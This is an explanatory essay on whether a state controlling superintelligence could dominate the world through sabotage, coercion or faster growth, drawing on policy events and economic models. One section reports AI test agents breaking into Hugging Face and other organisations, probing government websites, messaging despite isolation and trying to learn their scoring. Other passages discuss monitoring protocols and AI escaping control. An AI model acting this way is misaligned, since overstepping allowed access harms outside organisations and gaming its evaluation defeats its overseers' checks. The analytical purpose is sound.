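# State-controlled superintelligence, economic sabotage, and the domination of the world by one power

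## What exactly is the scenario, and where does it come from?

In the scenario of state-controlled superintelligence, one government controls AI far more capable than any human and uses it to grow its own economy and damage its rivals' economies until it can dictate to every other country. Some of the harm is hidden, such as a power grid that keeps failing or a research programme that keeps getting wrong answers, and some is open, such as a threat to stop selling a country the machines its factories run on. Other governments, including nuclear-armed ones, eventually comply because they see no way to refuse.

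In this scenario, people use AI to rule other people. A better-known worry is that AI will escape its makers' control and take power itself, which could end the scenario at any stage.

None of this had happened by December 2026, and no superintelligence existed. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls superintelligence hypothetical and reports that many leaders of the companies that build the most capable models think it could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers doubt that. Some of the evidence on the scenario concerns things that governments have already done, some comes from economic models whose results depend on their assumptions, and much is conjecture.

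### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though usage varies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anything from a system that beats the brightest people in every field to one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters here because machines no better than people could still transform an economy if there were enough of them, whereas claims that a country could disarm a nuclear power usually assume AI considerably better than people.

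The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to permit complete world domination. Whether an invention gives its owner such a lead depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that an invention that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

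A country can be much stronger than its opponents without being able to dominate them. Mateusz, in a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which he considers failures against far weaker opponents. Calling Iraq a failure is too sweeping, because the United States did overthrow the government it set out to overthrow. But the wars still show that an army can destroy another army and be unable to impose its will on the population.

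Economic sabotage is deliberate, usually covert damage by one state to another's production, finance, infrastructure or research. Economic coercion is openly cutting a country off from something it needs, or threatening to, in order to change its behaviour. A coercer has to identify itself, since an anonymous threat carries no demand, and it has to be able to stop, since the victim gives in to end the harm. A saboteur, by contrast, mostly wants to weaken the victim, and does best when the victim blames bad luck or bad engineering. Neither requires a superintelligence, and coercion doesn't require a state. Segal notes that large AI firms could cut weaker countries off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxation.

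A country is subjugated when it has no effective power to refuse another country's demands, whether or not foreign troops occupy it. A country that can still refuse is not subjugated, even if refusing does it great harm.

### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the scenario in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than people would also be better than people at designing still cleverer machines. He called this cycle an intelligence explosion and said it would leave human ability far behind. According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s.

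In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the political end point a "singleton". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The concept is deliberately broad and would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays nearly invisible.

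The state scenario already appears in that note as one of the reasons *for* wanting a singleton. Bostrom feared that a single state might obtain superintelligence first and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources, and he thought that a singleton created beforehand could lead to a fairer division. He granted that the state with the advantage might itself become the singleton. When a country ruins itself today, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. He worried that a world under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, because nothing would exist outside it, and that with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

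In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained how this end point could come about. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next project in ability, and a faster "takeoff" (the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it) widens the gap. Leaders in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size means little if takeoff lasts decades, but the leader may finish before the runner-up has properly started if it lasts only weeks.

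In Bostrom's version, the winner could be any project, possibly quite a small one, and he discussed governments mainly as powers that might monitor such projects or take them over. He also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use the advantage to form a singleton. This is a problem for the state version of the scenario, in which people still decide whether to do so.

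In a guest section of Katja Grace's summary post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies normally spread, and that the rest of the world overtakes any small group with a head start because it is so much larger. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A government could need a much smaller increase. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's output, about the American share, would equal all the others combined if its output tripled while theirs stood still.

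In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly. But the phrase "the AI race" remained ambiguous for years, and often meant only ordinary economic competition. Mateusz dates the change to 2024 and credits mainly two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to secure military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support it. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

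Aschenbrenner feared that China would use superintelligence for conquest. He advocated that the United States build it first, then use its lead to impose safety rules on the rest of the world and offer its adversaries a deal that left their internal affairs alone. To Beijing, this plan would look a lot like the threat it was meant to prevent, since it too ends with one side able to set terms that the other cannot refuse. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government sought AGI for a decisive advantage.

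By then the US government was using much the same vocabulary. In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House titled its AI Action Plan that July *Winning the Race*. In December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) tied leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". Trump opened a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), with the claim that the country still led the world.

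Dominance in this sense means competitiveness and security, which is far less than complete world domination. There is also no agreed point at which the race would be won. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications. The new term covers exactly what American law already called artificial intelligence, as the order's text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion with the scientists' term and judged current models nowhere near that level. That judgement is debatable, but the renaming is not evidence for or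 against it.

The new usage has since spread to diplomacy. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected global regulation of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

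### The steps the scenario needs

Stories of this kind tend to run from "first to superintelligence" to "ruler of the world" in one breath. Quite a lot has to happen in between:

1. **Command.** A government directs the system. Having the best AI on its territory is not enough. Katja Grace notes that copies of one AI might together outclass the rest of humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because different people control different copies.
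2. **Lead.** The government's advantage lasts long enough to be of use, or grows.
3. **Lopsided harm.** It can hurt its rivals more than they can hurt it.
4. **An answer to nuclear weapons.** It can neutralise its rivals' ability to retaliate, or can get its way without the kind of force that would provoke retaliation.
5. **No effective interference.** Rivals fail to stop it while they still can.
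6. **Choice.** Its leaders decide to dominate other countries.
7. **Endurance.** They can keep doing so, against resistance abroad and against rivals at home.

All seven conditions are necessary for lasting rule over the world, but several can be met in more than one way. A lead can be useful because it widens or because it persists. Growth, sabotage and coercion can partly substitute for one another. A country can outgrow the others, hold them back, or exploit their dependence on it, and any mixture works if the combined effect is large enough. It can either disarm a nuclear power or avoid fighting it. Command, the failure of rivals to interfere, and the choice to dominate have no substitutes. Endurance is necessary only for lasting domination, but even a few years of domination would be a catastrophe for the countries subjected to it.

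The scenario can be less likely than any single step suggests, because all seven steps must happen. If, purely for illustration, each step has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 48 per cent chance. At 70 per cent a step, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. But these figures can also make the scenario look too unlikely, because the steps share causes. A lead of several years would make lopsided harm, an answer to nuclear weapons and the failure of rivals all much more likely, while a lead of a few weeks might leave all three in doubt.

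Mateusz usefully separates possibility from feasibility. One can accept that some conceivable AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage and still doubt that any country could build it soon enough for a plan to depend on it.

The main camps differ largely over which step of the scenario, if any, would fail. Those who expect a decisive lead, a view Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", think that AI which improves AI will turn a small head start into one that rivals cannot close. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that fairly gradual progress could also produce such a lead. Those who expect diffusion, Christiano among them, think that trade, copying, leaks and theft will spread the technology before anyone can exploit a monopoly. Segal finds a related hope among middle powers such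 as India, Japan and South Korea, which are betting that wide use of AI will count for as much as inventing it. Others expect rivals to intervene. On that expectation, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence regime in 2025 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole command of superintelligence. A fourth camp largely shares the dominance camp's forecasts of speed and power, but thinks that neither a state nor anyone else would stay in control. People outside these four camps reject the premise, and expect AI to take over much human work without producing weapons that let one country prevail over the rest. Amadori and colleagues caution that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge between them.

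## Does any government control such a system, and could it?

No superintelligence exists, so no government controls one. Governments have some control over the companies that build today's most capable AI, but in December 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government commanded those companies in the way the scenario requires. The Chinese government had shown more power over its own companies than the US government had.

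A government can have at least four degrees of control over an AI company. It can regulate the company by setting rules about testing, reporting or safety. It can buy from the company and write conditions into the contract. It can order the company to deploy a system, or forbid it to. Or it can own the system or command the people who run it. The scenario requires this last degree of control, or a company willing to do what the government would otherwise command. A government that can only forbid a model's release cannot use the model to attack a rival's power grid.

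A government can have some forms of control over a company without having others. For example, it can block a company's exports without owning any of it, or own shares in a company without directing it.

### The United States

American AI is overwhelmingly private. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, against more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. He contrasts this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where the government took the lead in funding. The companies also know far more than officials about what their models can and can't do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that strategists will need technical information from the AI laboratories, just as early deterrence theorists needed it from nuclear scientists. But many of those scientists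 had built the bomb on a government project under military direction.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the federal programme that comes closest to state ownership. He told the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and train AI models for research, and he compared the effort with the Manhattan Project. The programme may give the government useful systems of its own, but it doesn't give officials control over the companies' best models.

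Regulation has been light. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated this as a sharp change of policy. Companies could decline, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

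The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance. These commitments might make the models safer, but the companies would still control them.

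Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At a meeting on 15 October, its members adopted a charter that gave them 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. They also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

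The task force was firmer about incidents in which AI systems cause harm. Its leaders called reporting them a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way to check compliance and no penalty for failing to report. On 17 October, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November. Its job, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, which is different from directing the companies that make it.

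The most revealing test of American control so far was a quarrel over a contract. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and was the first company of its kind to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a right to "all lawful use", and the two sides fell out over the winter of 2025–26. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

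- On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in its work.
- On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation that the Pentagon had made under one statute.
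- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation made under another.

The rulings differ because the two cases involve different statutes. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not one. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that this reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government.

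The Pentagon won the right to stop buying from Anthropic and to make its contractors stop too, but not the power to make Anthropic remove the restrictions. A government would need that power to command a superintelligence against its maker's wishes. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, so the punishment, if it was one, also looks bearable. Still, a less wealthy supplier might give way, and the Pentagon can take its business to a company with fewer scruples. Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt to intimidate the rest of the industry. He also notes that the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time, so each side depended on the other.

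The June 2026 restriction on foreign use of Anthropic's models came closer to a power to block deployment, but stopping a sale is much easier than making a company's engineers run an attack.

Government ownership of AI companies has so far only been discussed. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). One proposal would have had OpenAI donate shares to a public fund. A fund with a small holding could share in the profits but would have little say in what the models do. Ackerman went much further in an October opinion column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial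 Intelligence* (2026) argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central management, and that the current calls should be rejected as earlier ones were.

We can infer little from this about what the US government would do if it believed a decisive weapon was a year away. It took over the country's railways in December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War. But a laboratory would be harder to take over than a railway, because so much of its value lies in a small number of researchers who can resign. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the isolation and surveillance a secret project would need might deter the best researchers from joining.

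### China

Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party is "in command" of the country's technology firms. He means that the party sets long-term strategy and steers private effort towards the government's goals, while a policy called military-civil fusion speeds useful technology to the armed forces. He grants that the firms and the state don't always want the same things.

The Manus affair shows that the Chinese government can still exert power over an AI company that has moved abroad. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. The company behind it started in Beijing in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. Clubic's *Le traumatisme Manus* (2026) describes the government's response. The commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. In March the state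 planning agency summoned the two founders to Beijing and forbade them to leave the country. On 27 April the same agency banned the foreign investment and ordered the parties to undo the sale, although the investors had already received their money and the staff had already joined Meta.

Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have also needed government permission to travel abroad, a restriction previously kept for people such as nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the government later extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some key figures. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and no public decree lists the firms, so the extent of the system is uncertain. If the reports are right, Beijing has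 a partial answer to a problem that an American nationalisation would face, because researchers who resign can't easily take their skills abroad.

The technology itself is coming under similar rules. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models (the kind behind chatbots), agents and computing clusters. Days later a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The proposed controls apply to handing over the underlying technology or running it on servers overseas. Foreigners could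 still use Chinese models over the internet without approval, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

China's government has used powers of the third degree on founders, deals and exports. These measures all keep something inside the country. They are not evidence that officials choose what a laboratory trains, understand the resulting system better than American officials would, or could run it without the laboratory's staff. They do suggest that Beijing could move from blocking to commanding faster than Washington could, since it would meet less legal resistance. A Chinese laboratory that quarrelled with the army as Anthropic did would probably have much less hope of help from a court.

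### Could officials command something abler than themselves?

A government that owned a superintelligence would still have to get it to do what the government wanted. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself on this point. They accept for the sake of argument that the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow.

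If control failed, a system that could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm those of the country that built it. Nuclear weapons need people to fire them, but a superintelligence is militarily valuable partly because it can act on its own.

To give one country military dominance, the system would have to beat every other country's AI as well as its soldiers. Katzke and Futerman think a lead this large is plausible mainly if AI improves extremely fast, perhaps because AI is doing the research. Control is hardest in that case, because methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have little time to find new ones. A race makes loss of control even more likely by drawing money and people away from research on control.

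The argument is good, but it is comparative. It shows that losing control is likelier if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't. At one point Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability would be "high", which doesn't follow, and which sits oddly with their statement elsewhere that they take no position on the likelihood. The argument also weighs less against the slower, economic form of the scenario. A country that pulled ahead over ten years, using AI only modestly better than people, would have time to find and correct mistakes. (Its rivals would have ten years too.)

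People who think control is achievable rarely claim that officials will understand a superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* made the case for an American lead, expected researchers to achieve control in stages. They would start with a system somewhat more capable than themselves, make it reliable, and then use many copies of it to make its successors reliable. He found this nerve-racking but thought the technical problem was solvable, and he wanted a comfortable lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that a close race would leave no such margin.

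Another approach assumes that the system might be hostile and tries to make it useful anyway. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write computer programs and treated it as if it were trying to slip in hidden flaws. A weaker model that they trusted, GPT-3.5, checked the work, rewrote suspicious parts, and passed a limited number of cases to people. These arrangements caught or removed many more flaws than simpler ones did, while keeping most of the benefit of the stronger model. This is evidence that a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. But the gap in ability between those two models is much smaller than the gap between a minister and a superintelligence, and a program is easier to inspect than a plan to ruin an economy.

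Rulers have always directed people who know more than they do, such as the engineers who design submarine reactors. But human experts can check one another's work, and they can't make a million copies of themselves overnight.

My own reading of these arguments would be worth little beside evidence from actual systems, and 2026 supplied some.

### What happened when agents slipped their limits

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. It judged that they were mainly trying to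 find out how the test would be scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites.

A milder case caused a bigger stir in Washington. Between May and August, Anthropic's test agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not harmed. But *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the episode prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first "action". Clayton responded that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, which assigns blame but leaves open how to prevent another incident.

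These agents were far from superintelligent, they were running in tests, and their developers stopped them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they were seeking power. No government was running them, so they are not direct evidence of how well a government would control such a system. But they do show that an organisation can fail to keep a system within bounds, and can be slow to notice, even when it built the system, owns it and has strong reasons to control it. A ministry that took over the same system would have the same problem, probably with fewer people who understood the system.

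Covert sabotage would make such failures harder to catch. Hugging Face could announce that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI could then check its own records. If a government's agents strayed beyond their targets in a secret campaign, the government might hear nothing, because the victim wouldn't know which government to contact. The government could damage a hospital, or a nuclear power's early-warning system, without having decided to.

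### Who would "the state" be?

Even if the system could be controlled perfectly, it would matter who controlled it. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage over foreign armies is also an advantage over everyone at home. The few people in charge of the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would be far stronger than the rest of their country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to go along with it, but plotters would need far fewer if a superintelligence could do the work.

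Defenders of an American project usually answer that the constitution divides power for this reason. Aschenbrenner put his hopes in the wisdom of its framers. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any checks could effectively limit a power as great as a superintelligence. They add that a country racing to build one would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input, which leaves little room for political oversight. They suggest that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order.

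The Anthropic case shows how awkward that would be in practice. Anthropic built some refusals into its model, and the Pentagon treated them as a risk to national security. The Pentagon had a point, since no elected official had chosen those refusals and a private company could change them. But if a model does whatever its operator calls lawful, its safety depends on how the operator interprets the law. Someone has to decide what the system will refuse, and that decision gives them some control over how its power is used.

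In China the Party already holds power with few outside checks, so anyone using a superintelligence to take control would have fewer to overcome. Party leaders would also have reason to worry, because a laboratory chief or general who commanded the system could use it against them as easily as against anyone else. This fear might lead either government to divide control among several bodies, which would make it harder to seize power but would also slow the project.

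If the AI escapes control, the scenario fails because no state dominates the world. The scenario could still happen if a small group seizes power at home, because that group would then control the state. The group might be too busy keeping power to try to dominate other countries, or there might be nobody at home who could order it to stop.

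## Could the country with the best AI outgrow all the others combined?

A country could dominate the others without attacking any of them if its economy grew so large that theirs were tiny by comparison. This can happen in some growth models, but only if AI speeds up growth far more than most economists expect. The leader would also have to keep other countries from copying its technology until its economy was far ahead.

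### What happens when machines can do the work

A factory that buys more machines today soon runs short of people to operate them. Capital, such as machines and buildings, accumulates as an economy grows, but workers don't, so the shortage of workers limits output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution by making each worker about 2 per cent more productive each year.

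Now suppose that machines, including AI and robots, could do everything workers do. In the simplest case output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays the same, the machines multiply at a steady percentage rate, and output eventually grows at that rate too. This is exponential growth, and it could be very fast. If research also raises A, each machine builds more machines every year than it did the year before, so the percentage rate itself keeps rising. That is superexponential growth. Trammell and Korinek illustrate it with robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

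Whether one country can dominate depends more on which of the two kinds of growth occurs than on how fast it is. Two countries that both grow at 20 per cent a year will soon be very rich, but neither gains on the other. Under exponential growth, a country can gain only by growing faster than the rest, for example because it has the technology first. A leader with a quarter of world output that grew at 20 per cent a year while everyone else grew at 2 per cent would pass half in just under seven years. Its share would stop rising once the others had the same technology.

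Machines also need land, minerals and energy, and nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek show that if land keeps a fixed share of income, growth becomes exponential again. Its long-run rate is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can multiply. Today those inputs are mainly labour, and their share is about two-thirds. If machines replaced labour, only land would be left, with perhaps 5 per cent of income. Technical progress of 1 per cent a year would then produce annual growth of 20 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. Every country with the technology would grow at this rate, so their relative sizes would not change.

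AI could also automate the research that improves AI. New ideas usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which slows growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two loops that push the other way. Progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In one simulation, with all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, the model reached a singularity, the point at which its output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means only that nothing inside the model stops the acceleration.

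### Why most economists expect much less

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with good records and members of the public about how AI would affect the American economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above official forecasts. In a "rapid" scenario, where by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory, the median economist still forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050.

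A rise of that size would do little to help one country dominate the world. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of world output in 2026 and grows at 3.5 per cent a year until 2050, while the rest of the world grows at 2.5 per cent. Its share rises to about 30 per cent. The economists' 80 per cent range for growth in the rapid scenario was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent. But even at 7 per cent a year, the United States would produce just under half of world output in 2050.

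The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey of the same name, gives their reasons. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and firms take time to reorganise around new tools. Populations are ageing, and trade wars and other conflicts could cancel some of the gains. Several economists added that no developed country had ever sustained double-digit growth.

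The point about precedent is the weakest of these, since no developed country has ever had machines that could replace its workers either. Trammell and Korinek also point out that steady growth is itself recent, and began only after the Industrial Revolution sped growth up. The points about delay are stronger, and they matter a lot because a delay in the leader's growth gives its rivals time to copy.

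The most developed objection is that bottlenecks would limit growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of tasks, all of them necessary. Even if AI wrote software instantly and for free, somebody would still have to pour the concrete. In the paper's model, infinitely productive software would bring a one-off rise in output of only about 2 per cent, because software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. Infinitely productive machines for cognitive work worth a third of the economy would bring a one-off rise of about 18 per cent.

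Jones and Tonetti then simulated two scenarios in which automation spreads and speeds up research. In the first, which continues the historical pattern, growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti obtained one of its main inputs, the share of tasks automated in the past, by asking ChatGPT.

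Even the limited growth in this model might make the world economy very lopsided if only one country achieved it. The model's formula implies that a country that automated 95 per cent of its tasks with infinite productivity, and could never automate the rest, would multiply its output by about 3.6 before its growth slowed to almost nothing. If a country with a quarter of world output did that alone, its share would rise to about 55 per cent.

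*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up the harm, since breaking one link in a chain can be very damaging. A country might therefore find it easier to hurt a rival's economy with AI than to outgrow it.

Other estimates vary enormously. Karger and colleagues review work ranging from Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, to models in which growth accelerates without limit. The results differ partly because Acemoglu was estimating what firms would realistically do with AI in the near term, while the models at the other extreme assume that it can replace labour altogether. But when Karger and colleagues broke down the disagreement among their own experts, they found that most of it was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less was about how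 soon such AI would arrive, so a more capable model would not settle the argument on its own.

The survey leaves open the possibility of explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines this as growth about ten times faster than in today's rich economies, and gives about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century. It objects that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow. Jones and Tonetti have since calculated this, and their answer depends heavily on whether people remain essential to any task.

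### Why a bigger economy might pull away

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that this is possible, though he calls his case speculative and tentative. He starts from the fact that economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. The American economy, for example, is about eight times the size of the British one and would remain so.

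Then he supposes that AGI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work. A country can now turn output into more workers, which produce more output, which pays for more workers. He expects this loop, added to those that already exist, to make growth superexponential. To show what follows, he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 - kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. Doubling an economy therefore doubles its growth rate.

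As an illustration, take two economies of 25 and 15 units and set k at 0.001.

| Year | Leader's output (growth rate) | Follower's output (growth rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (2.5%) | 15 (1.5%) | 1.67 |
| 30 | 100 (10%) | about 27 (2.7%) | 3.7 |
| 38 | 500 (50%) | about 35 (3.5%) | 14 |

Under equal exponential growth, the ratio would still be 1.67 after 38 years. Here it has risen, even though the follower's output has more than doubled. The follower is on the same path as the leader, always about 27 years behind. The ratio rises because growth is speeding up, so the leader grows by a larger factor over 27 years.

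Davidson makes the same point with a different example. A leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of around 3 per cent. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the follower's and produces over 99 per cent of their combined output. The argument depends on output doubling every couple of years, and Davidson thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure could both eventually double in weeks.

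The equation can't hold for long, because it makes the leader's output in the example infinite in year 40. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which deals with AI capability rather than national output, argues that improvements probably can't come arbitrarily close together, because each takes some minimum time. In its account, growth would speed up as machines took over from people, then settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and stop at some final limit. If economies behave the same way, the leader's share of output will rise only while it grows faster than the follower. A follower that reached the same top growth rate before the gap became enormous would still be a substantial power.

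### Trade and the need for half the world

Davidson's equation ties a country's growth to its own size, but small rich countries today don't grow slowly just because they are small, partly because they can buy what larger countries make. Davidson takes this up as his first objection, arguing that if countries trade, the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries all got the same AI and traded with one another, their bloc would have three-quarters and would outgrow the United States.

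A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share through its lead in AI. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

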